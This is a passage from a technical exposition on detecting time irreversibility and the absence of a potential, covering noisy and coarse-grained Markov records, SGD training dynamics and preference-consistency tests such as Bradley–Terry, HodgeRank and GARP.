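The fault arises because the record adds the time of the unseen passage to the visit before the step. In a reversed film, the motor makes the same passage in the opposite direction, so the instrument would add that time to the visit at the other end, which now comes first. Recording a reversed film therefore gives a different result from reversing the recording. The data-processing inequality applies only to recording the reversed film, but the method reverses the recording.

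In their published reply, Bisker, Martínez and colleagues (2024) accepted that the counterexample was essentially correct. They restricted their claim to records for which the order of the two operations makes no difference. This is the case when the label at each instant depends only on the system's state at that instant, as it does when an instrument merges states. They maintained that their formula for the irreversibility of the record is exact.

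Martínez and colleagues also conceded that the claim in their original paper's title holds only if visit lengths depend on the previous state as well as the next one. Hartich and Godec had already acknowledged that this version could work. Suppose states 1 and 2 are visible and the instrument merges two others into H. Reversing time turns visits that enter H from 1 and leave to 2 into visits that enter from 2 and leave to 1. If the two kinds of visit have different length distributions, the system is irreversible. Martínez and colleagues simulated such a network with no net flow between states 1 and 2 and still obtained a positive lower bound. The bound's error was below 20% for records of more than 100,000 steps.

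The two sides now largely agree. In a review, Seifert adopts the same condition and warns that there is no complete theory yet for records that keep showing the last visited landmark. Schwarz, Hartich and Godec (2026), in *Milestoning Markov-jump dynamics*, split each wait into the time before the system finally departs and the time in transit. The time before departure doesn't depend on the destination, and the transit time causes the false alarm. The problem persists even when transits are so brief that the waiting times look like those of a memoryless chain. A tester with records of this kind should use only the order of the states, or relabel the data to give transit its own label.

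A related test applies to enzymes and molecular motors that can run in either direction. Piephoff and Cao (2025), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Cooperative Biomolecular Machines*, show that if no hidden current flows among the machine's internal states, completed forward and backward cycles have the same distribution of durations. Unequal distributions therefore indicate a hidden current, and the test works even though the visible process is driven.

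### Measurement noise

Random reading errors also hide information. In *Thermodynamic inference from noisy single-molecule time series*, Gingrich, Igoshin and colleagues (2026) proved that such errors can't make a reversible system look irreversible if each error depends only on the system's state at that moment. The probability of reading y and then y′ is the sum, over all pairs of true states x and x′, of the probability of x followed by x′ times the probabilities of reading x as y and x′ as y′. If every pair of true states is equally likely in either order, so is every pair of readings. The same argument works for longer sequences. In an irreversible system, such errors can lower the entropy production of the record but can't raise it.

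The theorem applies to unlimited data. In a finite recording, jitter can still raise the noise floor, which is why the local-velocity method gave estimates that were far too high. The proof also fails for a detector that responds immediately but whose signal fades slowly, because its output depends on earlier states. The detector's record would show sudden rises and gradual falls even if the system were reversible.

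Recording faster can make the estimate of entropy production worse. Suppose a three-state ring steps one way at rate 2 and the other way at rate 1, and 10% of readings show one of the two wrong states. The true entropy production is 0.69 nats per unit of time. Counting single transitions in a long record gives 0.12 when readings are 0.1 time units apart, but only 0.046 when they are 0.01 apart, because most of the apparent moves are then reading errors. At intervals of 0.3 the estimate falls to 0.038, because the ring often moves more than once between readings.

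A tester can look for this effect by keeping only every second or every tenth reading. If the estimate rises, noise is probably hiding some of the circulation. If the error probabilities are known, the tester can also correct for them. Gingrich and colleagues made this correction for a simulated ring of 20 states and recovered the true entropy production to within 1%, as long as the interval between readings was less than about 1.5 times the average time between moves.

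In *Random Coarse-Graining with Applications to Measuring Irreversibility*, Bao, Ohga and Ito (2026) calculated how much irreversibility remains detectable in a uniform ring of four states when each reading shows the preceding state with probability ε. After the tester removes false moves recorded while the true state is unchanged, the remaining fraction is (1 − ε)² + ε². An error rate of 10% leaves 82%, and the worst case, ε = 1/2, leaves half.

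### A potential that changes with time

A system can descend a potential at every moment and still circulate if the potential changes. Suppose three states form a ring, and conditions repeat in three phases. The first phase allows moves only between states 1 and 2 and makes state 2 lower in potential by log 8. The second does the same for states 2 and 3, with 3 lower, and the third for states 3 and 1, with 1 lower. If each phase lasts long enough for the system to settle, it begins the first phase with probability 0.8 of being in state 1 and 0.1 of being in each of the others. By the end of that phase, state 2 has probability 0.8. Each phase moves a net probability of 0.7 one step clockwise, so the system completes 0.7 laps per repetition on average, although it satisfies detailed balance at every moment.

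Raz, Subaşı and Jarzynski (2015), in *Mimicking Nonequilibrium Steady States with Stochastic Pumps*, proved that for any steadily circulating chain, one can construct a periodically changing potential that produces the same average probabilities, currents and entropy production. A tester who pools all the data can't distinguish the two using these averages.

The currents at each moment do differ. Raz and colleagues show that if the momentary rates satisfy detailed balance, the currents can't all run the same way round any loop. In the example, each phase has a current on only one edge, whereas a steadily circulating system always has a current round a complete loop. If the tester knows when the changes happen, they can line up many repetitions, estimate each phase's transition probabilities, and apply Kolmogorov's criterion to each phase. Comparing the first half of a recording with the second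 would miss a change that repeats many times in both.

Changing conditions do not always produce a net current. *Directed flow in non-adiabatic stochastic pumps* (2008) models the states as wells separated by barriers. If the well depths vary periodically but the barrier heights stay fixed, the net flow along every edge between states is zero over each period.

### A record that is still settling

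This false alarm can be large. In the earlier example of 3,000 walkers who all start in state A of a symmetric chain, the counts from their first two steps give an entropy production estimate of 0.49 nats per step, six times the value for the circulating three-state record.

The currents flow out of A and accumulate in B and C, so the number of moves into each state differs from the number out, and the currents again don't form a loop. The tester can drop the part of the recording before the proportions of time in each state stop changing. If the recording is too short for that, they can use the cycle affinity instead.

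### Momentum

A weight on a spring has a potential, but its recorded motion can appear to circulate. If we record whether the weight is left or right of centre and which way it is moving, it cycles through four states in this order: left moving right, right moving right, right moving left, left moving left. With little friction, it almost never goes through them in the opposite order, so Kolmogorov's criterion fails badly even if the weight is in equilibrium with the surrounding air.

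As with the earlier particle in a liquid, the tester has to flip the velocities when reversing time. If the tester reverses the order of the four states and swaps left and right in the direction of motion, the result is the original cycle. *Identification and quantification of irreversibility in stochastic systems* expresses this rule by multiplying each variable by +1 or −1 when reversing time, with +1 for positions.

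The tester can recognize this error by checking whether one recorded variable is the rate of change of another. On a plot with position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis, the motion always goes clockwise, because position increases when velocity is positive and decreases when it is negative. To avoid the error, the tester can change the sign of the velocities in the reversed record or test only the positions.

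In some systems the correct sign isn't obvious. Seifert discusses a microscopic particle that propels itself in a direction that slowly wanders. The direction should stay the same under time reversal if the propulsion is a force and flip if it is a velocity. The two choices give different entropy productions, and the equation of motion alone doesn't determine which is correct. Deciding between them requires a model of the chemical reactions that drive the particle.

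## Testing a learner trained with noisy gradients

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method for training neural networks, picks a random batch of training examples at each step, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, and moves the weights downhill by the gradient times a small number called the learning rate. Averaged over all possible batches, the update is exactly a step down the gradient of the full loss. But the noise from the random batches can make the weights fail a test of detailed balance, even if the weights have settled, the tester sees all of them, and the data never change.

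### Curvature and noise

Near a minimum of the loss, the drift of the weights is approximately −Hx, where x is the displacement from the minimum and H is the Hessian, the symmetric matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the noise is roughly constant there, the weights behave like the linear noisy systems of earlier sections. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei used this model in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017). *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the same model as a limit for a learner that starts at the minimum, but does not claim that the weights of a nonlinear network have a steady state.

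A linear system with drift −Bx and diffusion matrix D is reversible if and only if BD = DBᵀ, as Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues note. For a gradient learner B is the Hessian, which is symmetric, so the condition becomes

HD = DH.

Two symmetric matrices satisfy this when they share a set of perpendicular axes. The weights then move independently along each axis, as in any reversible linear system.

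The earlier pair of independent variables with correlated noise breaks this condition. For a general correlation c, H = diag(1, 2), and D has ones on the diagonal and c off it. The off-diagonal entries of HD are c and 2c, and those of DH are 2c and c, so the matrices commute only if c = 0. The steady-state covariance C solves HC + CH = 2D, which gives variances of 1 and 1/2 and a covariance of 2c/3. The local mean velocity is

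v = −Hx + DC⁻¹x = −(HC − D)C⁻¹x.

The matrix HC − D has zeros on the diagonal and −c/3 and c/3 off it. Putting v into the formula for entropy production gives

e = (c/3)² × (1 + 2)/(1 − c²) = c²/(3(1 − c²)),

where 1 + 2 is the sum of the curvatures and 1 − c² is the determinant of D. The entropy production is 0 at c = 0, the earlier value of 0.11 at c = 0.5, and 1.42 at c = 0.9. The loss is the same in all three cases.

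A unit of time here is 1/η updates, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the learner produces 0.0011 nats per update. Reliably detecting one circulating current takes about 16 nats, so the test needs at least 14,000 updates. Changing the learning rate or the batch size multiplies D by a constant, which cancels in the formula, so neither change removes the circulation.

A small regression problem shows where c comes from. A model with two weights predicts a number from two inputs. Two of its four training examples have inputs (1, √2) and the other two have inputs (1, −√2), which makes the Hessian diag(1, 2). Suppose the best-fitting model predicts too high for one example in each pair and too low for the other by the same amount. If that amount is 1 for both pairs, the noise matrix is proportional to H and the learner is reversible. If it is 1.22 for the first pair and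 0.71 for the second, the average squared error is still 1 and the loss is the same function of the weights. But the first pair now produces larger gradients than the second, so the noise in the two weights has a correlation of 0.5 and the entropy production is 0.11.

*Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (Gross, Raulf and Räth, 2024) studies the same mismatch in larger linear models with random data. The noise matrix becomes proportional to the Hessian only in the limit of infinitely many training examples, so detailed balance fails with finite data. If the model has more weights than examples, it can fit every example exactly. The noise then vanishes at the solution and the weights stop moving, which leaves nothing to test.

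Even when a learner is reversible, a potential estimated from the states it visits can have a different shape from the loss. When the noise matrix is proportional to H, as in the first version of the regression problem, the weights spread equally far in both directions, so the estimated potential is a round bowl even though the loss curves twice as steeply along one axis as the other.

### Early evidence

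Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference*, argued that deep networks never settle in the usual sense and that their most likely trajectories are closed loops. They measured the noise matrix in three small image classifiers and found that its rank was 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights, so the noise is far from equal in all directions. Unequal noise is not sufficient for circulation, although their theory treats it as sufficient. In the first version of the regression problem, the noise is twice as strong in one direction as in the other, and the learner is still reversible. Circulation depends on whether the axes of the noise line up with those of the loss's curvature.

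To look for loops, they trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data), saved the weights after each one and discarded the first 1,000. The changes in the weights contained slow components, and the weights stayed correlated with their past values over long delays. This is indirect evidence of loops at best, because a single weight's frequency spectrum and its correlations with its own past are the same whether the record is read forward or backward. Weights that were still drifting slowly would also produce slow components.

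Breaking detailed balance may matter little for what a learner finds. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics* (Angelini, Cavaliere and colleagues, 2023) compares two algorithms that search for a way to colour a graph's nodes with five colours so that no two neighbours match. The first violates detailed balance. It proposes a new colour for one node and accepts it if the number of clashes doesn't rise on a random sample of the edges, which plays the role of the batch. The second is the Metropolis algorithm, which satisfies detailed balance and accepts some changes that add clashes, at a rate set by a temperature.

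They paired each sample size with the temperature at which both algorithms first stalled at the same number of clashes. For example, sampling 92% of the edges matched a temperature of 0.49. The algorithms' average times to find a colouring hidden in the graph also agreed for graphs of 1,000 to 100,000 nodes, although the matching did not use these times.

### Measurements on trained networks

Huang and Deng's review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), treats training as a process that need not reach equilibrium, because its noise depends on direction, the weights and the data. Direct measurements of training's time asymmetry are recent.

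Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, tested networks that classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The test measures the curvature of the loss along the direction of one update, at the weights before and after it. It subtracts the first curvature from the second and multiplies the difference by the squared length of the step. Swapping the two sets of weights reverses the sign of the result. In a reversible steady state both orders are equally likely, so the average is zero.

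The networks had 44,000 or 176,000 weights and trained with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each update. Itin ran 24 of them, saved 32 states from each run and sampled 64 possible updates at every state. In two runs, parts of the network had stopped working. The average was significantly different from zero in 16 of the other 22 runs and negative in all 16, so updates tended to end where the loss was less curved along their path. Curvature fell by between 0.4% and 6% across the settings. In those 16 runs, the estimated lower bound on the divergence between forward and reversed pairs of states was 0.06 to 0.54 nats per update.

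All of these networks were minimising a fixed loss on fixed data. The CIFAR-100 networks had not completely settled after two million updates. The gradient's size and several related quantities were still rising slowly, so part of these networks' asymmetry may come from settling.

Itin's test can also miss circulation. If the loss is exactly quadratic, its curvature is the same everywhere and the test always gives zero, even for the two-weight learner with an entropy production of 0.11. To measure circulation directly, Itin simulated a small network learning to copy a fixed one, and compared how well each weight predicts the others one update later with how well the others predict it. In one group of runs, the predicted circulation was almost zero, and the measured value equalled its noise floor. In another, with a more nonlinear network and stronger weight decay (which shrinks all weights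 by a fixed fraction at each update), the measured circulation was 1.8 to 2.6 times the noise floor and 74% to 85% of the predicted value.

### Why finite steps leave a direction in time

Discrete updates can reveal the direction of time even without circulation. For example, a learner might have one weight x, loss hx²/2 and no noise. A gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh. Running the rule backwards, by adding the gradient at the new weight instead of subtracting it, then multiplies the weight by 1 + ηh. The weight ends at (1 − η²h²)x, or 0.99x when ηh = 0.1. The step is therefore not reversible, although a learner with one weight always has a potential.

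*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gap is proportional to the gradient of the squared length of the update. It also proves that three other measures of irreversibility agree with the gap when steps are small. Plain gradient descent with a finite step therefore approximately follows a different potential, L + (η/4)|∇L|², where L is the loss. The extra term favours regions where the updates are small. In the paper's experiment, raising the learning rate fivefold reduced the fluctuations of the updates in a small language-model network but increased them in a linear model.

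Exact records of the weights can also make the entropy production infinite. With a finite training set, each update can reach only finitely many points, and usually no batch would return the weights to their previous values in one step. Ziyin and colleagues dealt with this by adding artificial noise and taking the limit as that noise went to zero.

Itin describes a case in which two snapshots are enough to tell which came first. Many networks normalise their layers, so multiplying a group of weights w by a constant leaves the output unchanged. The gradient for that group is then perpendicular to w. If each update also shrinks the weights by a fraction γ, plain SGD always gives w·w′ = (1 − γ)|w|², where w′ is the group after the update. If the snapshots are swapped, the equation holds only if the update did not change the length of w.

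### Testing the average update

The motion of the weights combines drift and noise, but only the drift has to be a gradient. A tester who can copy the learner can measure the drift alone:

1. Save the weights and anything else the update depends on, such as running averages.
2. Move the weights a short distance h along a random direction v. Let the learner make one update, record it and restore the saved state. Repeat with many batches and average the updates, divided by the learning rate.
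3. Do the same after moving the weights by −hv, and by hu and −hu for a second random direction u.
4. Use the four averages to compute uᵀJv − vᵀJu, the difference used earlier to estimate the asymmetry of a network without derivatives. Repeat for many pairs of directions at several saved states.

The learner should make only one update per reset. After two updates, the average displacement also depends on how the first update's noise interacts with changes in curvature, and that contribution is not, in general, the gradient of any function.

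Averaging fresh batches can be slow. If the gradient noise has a standard deviation of s in each direction, averaging n batches at each of the four points leaves an error of about s/(h√n) in the difference. With s = 1 and h = 0.1, the error is still 0.1 after 10,000 batches per point. Using the same batches at all four points is much more efficient. In plain SGD, the update on any single batch is the gradient of that batch's loss, so its Jacobian is symmetric and the difference is zero for every batch, apart from rounding and a small error from the finite size of h. For an update without a potential, such as temporal-difference learning on the three-state ring, the average difference remains nonzero for most pairs of directions.

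If noise remains, the square of the estimated difference is biased upwards. The tester can avoid this by estimating the difference from two separate sets of batches and multiplying the two estimates.

Testing whether the motion is reversible can give the wrong answer about whether the average update is a gradient. The regression learner with unequal errors is irreversible, although its average update is a gradient. The opposite error occurs for the earlier system with drift (−2x + y, 2x − 4y) and noise strengths 1 and 2, which is reversible even though its drift is not a gradient.

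### Momentum

With momentum, the learner's state includes a velocity as well as the weights. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) models such a learner as a particle with mass η(1 + β)/2 and friction 1 − β, where η is the learning rate and β is the fraction of the old velocity kept at each update. For η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the weights oscillate along every direction whose curvature exceeds 0.026, and their path circulates in a plot of weight against velocity.

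Kunin and colleagues assumed that the noise matrix and the Hessian commute. In that case, motion along each shared axis behaves like the earlier weight on a spring, at its own temperature, and the circulation is not evidence of irreversibility. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* that SGD with momentum does not satisfy detailed balance in general.

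The only precaution needed to test the average update is to restore the same velocity before every trial. The velocity then adds the same constant to every update, and a constant does not change the Jacobian.

Kunin and colleagues also found that trained networks may have no steady state to record. They resumed training five image classifiers whose performance had stopped improving. Over ten more epochs, the weights kept moving away from their starting point, and the squared distance grew as a power of the number of updates.

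### Adaptive step sizes

Adam and similar methods divide each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient, so each weight has its own learning rate. Suppose there are two weights with learning rates 1 and 0.5, and the Hessian has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. The Jacobian of the average update has off-diagonal entries of −1 and −0.5 and an asymmetry ratio of 0.14. Dividing each row by the corresponding weight's learning rate restores the symmetry, because separate learning rates only change the metric. The tester can read the rates from the optimiser's saved state.

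The correction is exact only if the running estimates stay fixed during the trial. With Adam's usual settings, a new batch contributes 0.1% to them, so the error is small over one update. Over a long run the estimates change with the weights, so the metric changes too. Ziyin and colleagues therefore apply their theory to Adam only where its effective update has a symmetric Jacobian.

Unequal learning rates also change the condition for reversibility. Itin considers two groups of weights that affect each other's gradients and have independent noise. SGD is reversible only if the learning rate times the variance of the gradient noise is the same for both groups. In simulations where this product differed between the groups by factors of 2.1 and 4.2, the measured circulation was within 2% of the theoretical value.

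### Changing data

If the data change during training, so does the loss, and a changing potential can drive a circulation. The tester should therefore use the same data for every trial.

Many programs cause a milder version of this problem by shuffling the training set and using every example once before repeating any. The next batch then depends on which examples remain, so the current weights alone don't determine the probabilities for the next step. Itin avoided this by drawing every batch independently from the whole training set.

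Choosing what to hold fixed is harder when the learner influences its own data. Suppose the weight θ₁ predicts a quantity that always equals aθ₂, and θ₂ predicts one that always equals bθ₁. The average update is (aθ₂ − θ₁, bθ₁ − θ₂). With the data held fixed, the Jacobian is minus the identity, which is symmetric, so the learner passes. If the data respond to the weights, the off-diagonal entries are a and b, and the learner passes only if they are equal. Holding the data fixed tests whether the learner descends a loss on the examples it receives, but the data have to respond if the test is to show whether the learner and its surroundings together descend any potential.

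### Learners that cannot be reset

An engineer can often copy a deployed system and test the copy on logged data. When copying is impossible, as with any animal, the tester has only one history and must estimate the drift and the noise separately from it. The linear fit used on brain recordings can do this, since its matrix gives the drift and the scatter around the fit gives the noise.

For the two-weight learner with c = 0.5, the difference between the two fitted cross-terms has a standard error of about 3.1/√T after T units of time. Reducing this error to 0.1 takes about 94,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01, nearly seven times the minimum needed to detect the circulation. A tester who stopped early could therefore be confident that the system was irreversible without knowing whether its drift was the cause. The fit also describes only the region the learner visited.

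Animals pose a further difficulty because nobody can record all the synapses that learning changes. One approach replaces the synapses with a few numbers that describe behaviour, such as how strongly each cue influences a choice. In 2020 Zoe Ashwood and colleagues did this for rats and mice that were learning to judge stimuli. They split the trial-to-trial changes in these numbers into a part predicted by a learning rule and a random part, and compared several rules. A standard policy gradient rule accounted for about 30% of the updates in one group of mice, and a version with added baseline terms accounted for 92%. This method finds the best of the rules compared, but testing whether the animal's learning has any objective would require estimating the drift without assuming a rule and checking its Jacobian.

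Work on neural recordings has estimated drift more directly, but the drift is in brain activity rather than in learning. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026) follows animals over 15 days as they learn to respond to a cue. The drift before the cue hardly changed, while the drift evoked by the cue grew stronger. A model in which only the drift changed, with a fixed rule for turning activity into responses, explained most of the improvement in performance. The paper proposes a learning mechanism that needs no explicit cost function, and supports it with a simulation. Such a mechanism would not settle whether learning descends a potential, because a learning rule can have a potential that the animal never computes.

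The noise in an animal's learning also has several possible sources. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) studies why neural responses to a familiar stimulus change over time. Neuroscientists call this change drift, although much of it is random. In simulated networks, random changes in the synapses made responses wander faster when more neurons represented the stimulus. Noise from the random order of experiences, which is closer to the batch noise of SGD, had a more complicated effect. Recordings from populations of different sizes might therefore help separate the two sources.

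## Testing choices for a single utility function

When the only evidence about an agent is what it chooses, a utility function takes the place of the potential. It assigns a number to every option, and the agent chooses the available option with the highest number. Real agents often choose differently when offered the same two options again. In that case, the tester can estimate choice probabilities and apply Kolmogorov's criterion to them.

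### The cycle test for repeated choices

Let p(A, B) be the probability that an agent chooses A over B. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo devised in 1928 for rating chess players and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952, gives each option a utility u and sets

p(A, B) = e^(u(A)) / (e^(u(A)) + e^(u(B))).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of choosing A over B, p(A, B)/p(B, A), are e^(u(A) − u(B)). The log-odds are the difference between two utilities, so they sum to zero around any cycle, and the product of the odds is one. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) points out that this is Kolmogorov's criterion with choice probabilities in place of transition probabilities. *The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) proves that choice probabilities satisfy this condition on every cycle exactly when they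 fit the model, with utilities that are unique up to an added constant.

If the winner of each game of pool stays at the table and challengers come forward at random, the sequence of players who hold the table is a Markov chain. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, this chain is reversible, its potential is −u, and each player holds the table for a share of the games proportional to e^u. An agent that keeps what it has until it receives a better offer behaves in the same way. However, *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (2024) notes that a chain with occasional jumps to a random state, like the one behind Google's PageRank, is not reversible. If something resets the agent at random, the tester should examine its choices between pairs and not the sequence of options it holds.

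An agent can fail the test without any cycle in its majority choices. Suppose it chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each 80% of the time. Its majority choices follow the ranking A, B, C. But the product of the choice probabilities is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for A over B, B over C and C over A, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for the reverse choices, so the cycle affinity is log 4, or 1.39. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds of 4 for A over B and 4 for B over C imply odds of 16 for A over C, which is a choice rate of 94.1% instead of 80%. By the earlier formula for the standard error of an affinity, about 80 comparisons of each pair would detect this failure with 80% power.

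The agent may still have a single fixed ranking. If it always knows which option it prefers but presses the wrong button 20% of the time, it will produce exactly these rates. In that case, the product test fails because of the agent's pattern of errors, even though its ranking is fixed.

Louis Thurstone's model from the 1920s also has a single utility function. It adds independent, normally distributed noise to each utility and selects the option with the higher total. Given rates of 80% for A over B and B over C, it predicts 95.4% for A over C, so it also fails the product test, though narrowly. Distinguishing it from Bradley–Terry on these three options would take about 4,200 comparisons per pair. Hamilton and colleagues remark that the two models usually fit data about equally well.

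*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) shows that with n options and k comparisons of every pair, the smallest typical departure from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). A few comparisons per pair are therefore enough if there are many options. *The Bradley-Terry condition is L_1-testable* (Georgakopoulos and Tyros, 2016) gives an algorithm that distinguishes choice probabilities that fit the model from those that no such model approximates. Its running time doesn't grow with the number of options.

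The order in which the tester presents the options can create a cycle. Suppose an agent has no preferences but picks the first option shown 60% of the time. If the tester always shows the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, the agent seems to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and this cycle has an affinity of 1.22. Makur and Singh describe the same problem in sport, where the model doesn't account for home advantage. Showing every pair equally often in both orders removes this effect.

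### Weaker forms of consistency

An agent with a single ranking can fail the product test if its errors follow an unusual pattern, so testers often use two weaker conditions. Both apply when the agent chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the agent to choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that it choose A over C at least half the time.

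Bradley–Terry choices always satisfy the strong condition. The utility difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. Neither of these is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either one. The strong condition implies the weak one. The examples below all have the same first two rates.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Bradley–Terry | Strong transitivity | Weak transitivity |
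|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The argument for strong transitivity works for any model in which the choice probability never falls as the utility difference grows, including Thurstone's model and the agent that presses the wrong button. A failure of strong transitivity therefore rules out all such models. If no pair is tied, a failure of weak transitivity means that the majority choices form a cycle, so no ranking fits them.

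Small samples can produce majority cycles by chance. If an agent is indifferent between three options and the tester compares each pair an odd number of times, either option in a pair is equally likely to win the majority. Two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so an indifferent agent shows a majority cycle in a quarter of triples on average. Strang and colleagues warn that uncertain data can easily look like genuine intransitivity.

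### Agents with more than one ranking

An agent can fail strong transitivity even though each of its choices makes sense. Suppose it is offered a concert ticket, the same ticket with a free drink, and a theatre ticket. It always takes the drink when all else is equal, but on any given day it is as likely to be in the mood for music as for theatre. It therefore always chooses the concert with a drink over the plain concert, and chooses the plain concert over the theatre 50% of the time. Strong transitivity then requires it to choose the concert with a drink over the theatre every time, but the actual rate is probably just above 50%. The condition fails because the agent's mood raises or lowers its utility for both concert options together.

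Economists describe such an agent with a random utility model, in which the agent randomly draws a complete utility function for each decision and maximises it. Some writers use the term more narrowly, as in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), where it means one fixed score per option plus independent noise. This narrower model guarantees strong transitivity, but the economists' version doesn't guarantee even weak transitivity.

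For example, suppose an agent draws one of three rankings with equal probability: A, B, C; or B, C, A; or C, A, B. Two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. The agent therefore makes each of these choices two thirds of the time, and its majority choices form a cycle. The affinity is log 8, the same as for the earlier three-state ring. Condorcet found the same paradox in elections, where the rankings come from different voters instead of one agent's changing moods. Chawla and colleagues trace the paradox back to Ramon Llull's work on church elections in the thirteenth century.

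Pairwise choice rates can also rule out a mixture of rankings. Any one ranking agrees with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so for any mixture of rankings, p(A, B) + p(B, C) + p(C, A) must lie between 1 and 2. With three options, any rates that meet this condition can come from some mixture. The sum in Condorcet's example is exactly 2. The last row of the table gives 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3, so no mixture of rankings can produce it. An agent with those rates must be responding to something about the pair, such as which features stand out when it compares those two options.

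The tests in this section so far can also miss a mixture of rankings. An agent that follows the ranking A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half chooses each option in every pair 50% of the time. Its choices fit a Bradley–Terry model with equal utilities, just as an indifferent agent's would. To find the two rankings, the tester needs several choices made under the same ranking, since those will agree with each other.

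### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

When choices fail the product test, the tester will want to know how much of the pattern a single utility function still explains. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced a method for this, now known as HodgeRank. It is the counterpart on a graph of the Helmholtz decomposition. Each option is a node, and each pair that the agent has compared is an edge carrying a number Y, such as the log-odds of the choice. The method finds the scores s whose differences come closest to these numbers, by minimising

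Σ wᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ − Yᵢⱼ)²,

where wᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons of i and j and Yᵢⱼ is positive if the agent favours i. The score differences are the ranking part of the data, and what remains is the cyclic part. The two are perpendicular, so their squared sizes add up to that of the data. The cyclic part's share of the total is the cyclicity ratio, the analogue of λ², the antisymmetric share of a Jacobian.

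In the example with three rates of 80%, the log-odds are 1.386 for each of A over B, B over C and A over C. They sum to 1.386 + 1.386 − 1.386 = 1.386 around the cycle A, B, C, A. If every pair has the same weight, the cyclic part is a third of this sum, 0.462, on each edge. Subtracting it leaves 0.924 for A over B, 0.924 for B over C and 1.848 for A over C, which are the differences between scores of 0.924, 0 and −0.924. The cyclicity ratio is (3 × 0.462²)/(3 × 1.386²) = 1/9, so a single utility function accounts for 89% of the squared log-odds. In Condorcet's example, the scores are all equal and the ratio is 1.

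The cyclic part divides into a part that shows up in triangles and a harmonic part that appears only around longer loops. Jiang, Lim and colleagues illustrate the harmonic part with six options whose comparisons are consistent on every triangle but form a cycle through all six. This can happen only if the agent has not compared some pairs. The missing comparisons leave a hole in the graph, like the missing origin in the earlier plane example.

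The two parts affect a ranking differently. Suppose diners' combined preferences form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all diners prefer the second group to the first. These cycles are local, so the ranking is reliable for options far apart in it but not for close ones. A large harmonic part undermines the ranking as a whole.

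The result depends on the scale used for the edge values. The first row of the table has no cyclic part in log-odds, but if Y is the difference between the two choice probabilities, the edge values are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.882, and the cyclicity ratio is 2.2%. As with the units of a Jacobian, the tester should choose the scale before looking at the result. Log-odds become infinite if the agent makes the same choice every time, the same problem that the alga's missing transition caused.

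HodgeRank gives missing comparisons no weight. Strang and colleagues show that filling them in by random sampling overstates how cyclic the preferences are. Conditions can also change between comparisons. When Jiang, Lim and colleagues ranked six films from Netflix ratings, they compared two films only through ratings that the same customer gave in the same month, because the average scores of several films had drifted over the 74 months of data.

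### Purchases and the generalized axiom

A shopper typically chooses once from each set of options, so there are no probabilities to estimate. But each set contains everything the shopper could have bought with the same money, so a single purchase reveals a preference over many alternatives. If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, x is directly revealed preferred to y. If y would have cost less, the preference is strict.

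The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) prohibits cycles. If a chain of direct revealed preferences leads from x to y, then y must not be strictly revealed preferred to x. Any consumer who maximises a utility function that rises with every good obeys this rule, for the same reason that a system descending a function can't return to an earlier state. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse. According to his theorem, as stated in *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), a finite set of purchases is consistent with maximising a continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it obeys GARP.

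Suppose a consumer has 10 dollars to spend on apples and bread. On Monday apples cost 1 dollar and loaves cost 2, and the consumer buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the consumer buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. On each day the other day's basket would have cost only 8 dollars, so the consumer strictly preferred Monday's basket on Monday and Tuesday's basket on Tuesday. No increasing utility function can produce both purchases.

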